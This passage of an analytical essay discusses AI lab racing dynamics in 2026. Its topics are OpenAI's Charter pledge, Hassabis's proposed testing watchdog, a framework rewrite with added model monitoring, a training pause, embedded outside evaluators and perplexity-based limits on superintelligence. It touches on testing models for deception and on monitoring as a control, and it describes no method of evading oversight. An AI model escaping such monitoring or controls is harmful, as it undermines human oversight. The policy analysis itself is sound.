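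The numerical condition is hardest to meet when the race is close. Legg said around the end of November 2026 that there was a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2028. If he is right and three labs are equally likely to build it first, each has about a 22 percent chance of doing so by then. None of them would meet the Charter's typical condition, even though AGI would be more likely than not to arrive within roughly two years. Only a lab with a large lead would meet it, and in the model such a lab can already be careful.

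When Google released Gemini 3 and moved ahead in late 2025, OpenAI declared a code red and did not offer to help Google. This was probably consistent with OpenAI's Charter, because Hassabis was then saying that AGI was five to ten years away. His forecast of October 2026 is much closer to the Charter's two-year limit. If Google came to expect AGI within two years and held a clear lead, OpenAI would have to say whether it considered Google safety-conscious.

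OpenAI would face problems whether it kept its pledge or broke it. Investors have funded OpenAI on the understanding that it is trying to win customers from Google, and they might object if it gave Google its research instead. If OpenAI refused to help, the pledge would lose whatever power it still has to reassure other labs. A general rule for slowing down would avoid the problem, because no lab would have to concede to a competitor.

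### Proposals and pauses in 2026

Hassabis proposed a rule of that sort in July 2026, a few weeks before he stopped running Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes his plan for a body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. He based it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. AI companies would pay for it, and it would answer to the US government.

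At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body's experts would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The same rules would apply to open and closed models from every country. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, whereas DeepMind's leaders had asked for only three independents out of nine when they tried to limit Google's control during Project Mario.

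The proposal addresses several weaknesses of a private agreement. Every lab would face the same tests, so a careful one would lose less by waiting, and a government could punish anyone who cheated. A public body could also ask companies to slow down together with less risk of their being accused of colluding against their customers. Thirty days is far less than the six months GPT-4 had, but more than the few days testers complained about.

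Hassabis had once hoped that a single project with a long lead could stop when a system looked dangerous. A watchdog would let several competing labs do the same, but only if it could make all of them stop. The United States can keep a foreign model out of its market but cannot prevent a foreign lab from training one. Hassabis also warned that within 18 months open-source models, which nobody can recall once they are public, might have dangerous abilities that no government could control.

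Events at rival companies partly explain Hassabis's timing. The month before, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to avoid similar treatment. Hassabis told Axios that this had been "a bit of a wake-up call" and that other lab leaders broadly agreed with him. He wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year. Companies that face unpredictable orders may well prefer a regulator with clear rules, so self-interest and concern for safety both favored creating one.

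In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework because its new model Astra was approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also introduced monitoring that increased its compute use by about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is expensive for a company that spends billions on chips, but the effect on the model's ability may be smaller. If OpenAI made up for the monitoring by training a model with about a sixth less compute, Kaplan's scaling law suggests that the model's loss would be only about 1 percent higher.

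The rewriting also shows the limits of rules that a company makes for itself. OpenAI changed its framework just as a model was about to reach the framework's highest danger level, and nobody else had to agree. This change added protection, but OpenAI could have weakened the rules in the same way.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later acknowledged that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. *Racing to the Precipice* gives no reason to expect a lab with close rivals to stop by itself. But OpenAI had to answer for a failure, though one much less severe than the disaster in the paper's model, and it had reason to worry about its reputation and what its systems might do next. Google was releasing Gemini 4 that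 autumn, so at least one rival kept moving while OpenAI dealt with its problems.

The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for labs to slow development. Altman said he agreed, and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had begun this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will evaluate the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the goals people intend) and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The protocols for the assessments cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

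Hassabis had already called for outside testing in July, and his watchdog would have more power than the evaluators Altman invited in. Amodei also wanted binding regulation, through an agency like the one that oversees American aviation. By the autumn, all three men supported some outside check on their companies, though they differed over who should have the authority. In terms of Askell and colleagues' inequality, outside evaluators can raise a rival's estimate of the chance that OpenAI will take care, but only if they are free to publish bad news.

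On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass human abilities. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reproduces a post in which Altman said the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Common standards would keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. They did not want a race with a sole winner, but they still wanted competition, which they said encourages innovation and prevents any one organisation from gathering too much power.

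This proposal differs greatly from Altman's 2015 argument that somebody would build AGI and that it should be someone other than Google. It also suits OpenAI, which had just lost time to its rivals by pausing alone, because shared limits would oblige Google and Anthropic to accept some of the same restraint. A selfish motive doesn't make the proposal bad. In the models above, agreements last because they serve each company's interest.

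Labs need a measure to set a limit, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which it called its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, or piece of text. It is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the model's loss, so GPT-3's loss of 1.73 gives a perplexity of about 5.6, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. OpenAI published its own models' progress on this measure even though the information was commercially sensitive. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November.

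Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for an agreement. Two companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and divide it into tokens the same way. Training after the first phase can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its perplexity, so a lab could obey the limit and still build a more dangerous system. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether people can control the model. OpenAI wanted other tests alongside it, and proposed that the first threshold depend mainly on how well developers can monitor a model's behaviour.

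Someone would still have to run those tests and decide what happens to a lab that fails. A body like the one Hassabis proposed in July could do both, and it could use OpenAI's limits as the threshold for ordering a slowdown. Until such a body exists, the first lab to reach a threshold has to choose between stopping alone, as OpenAI did in September, and continuing on its own judgement that the safeguards are good enough.
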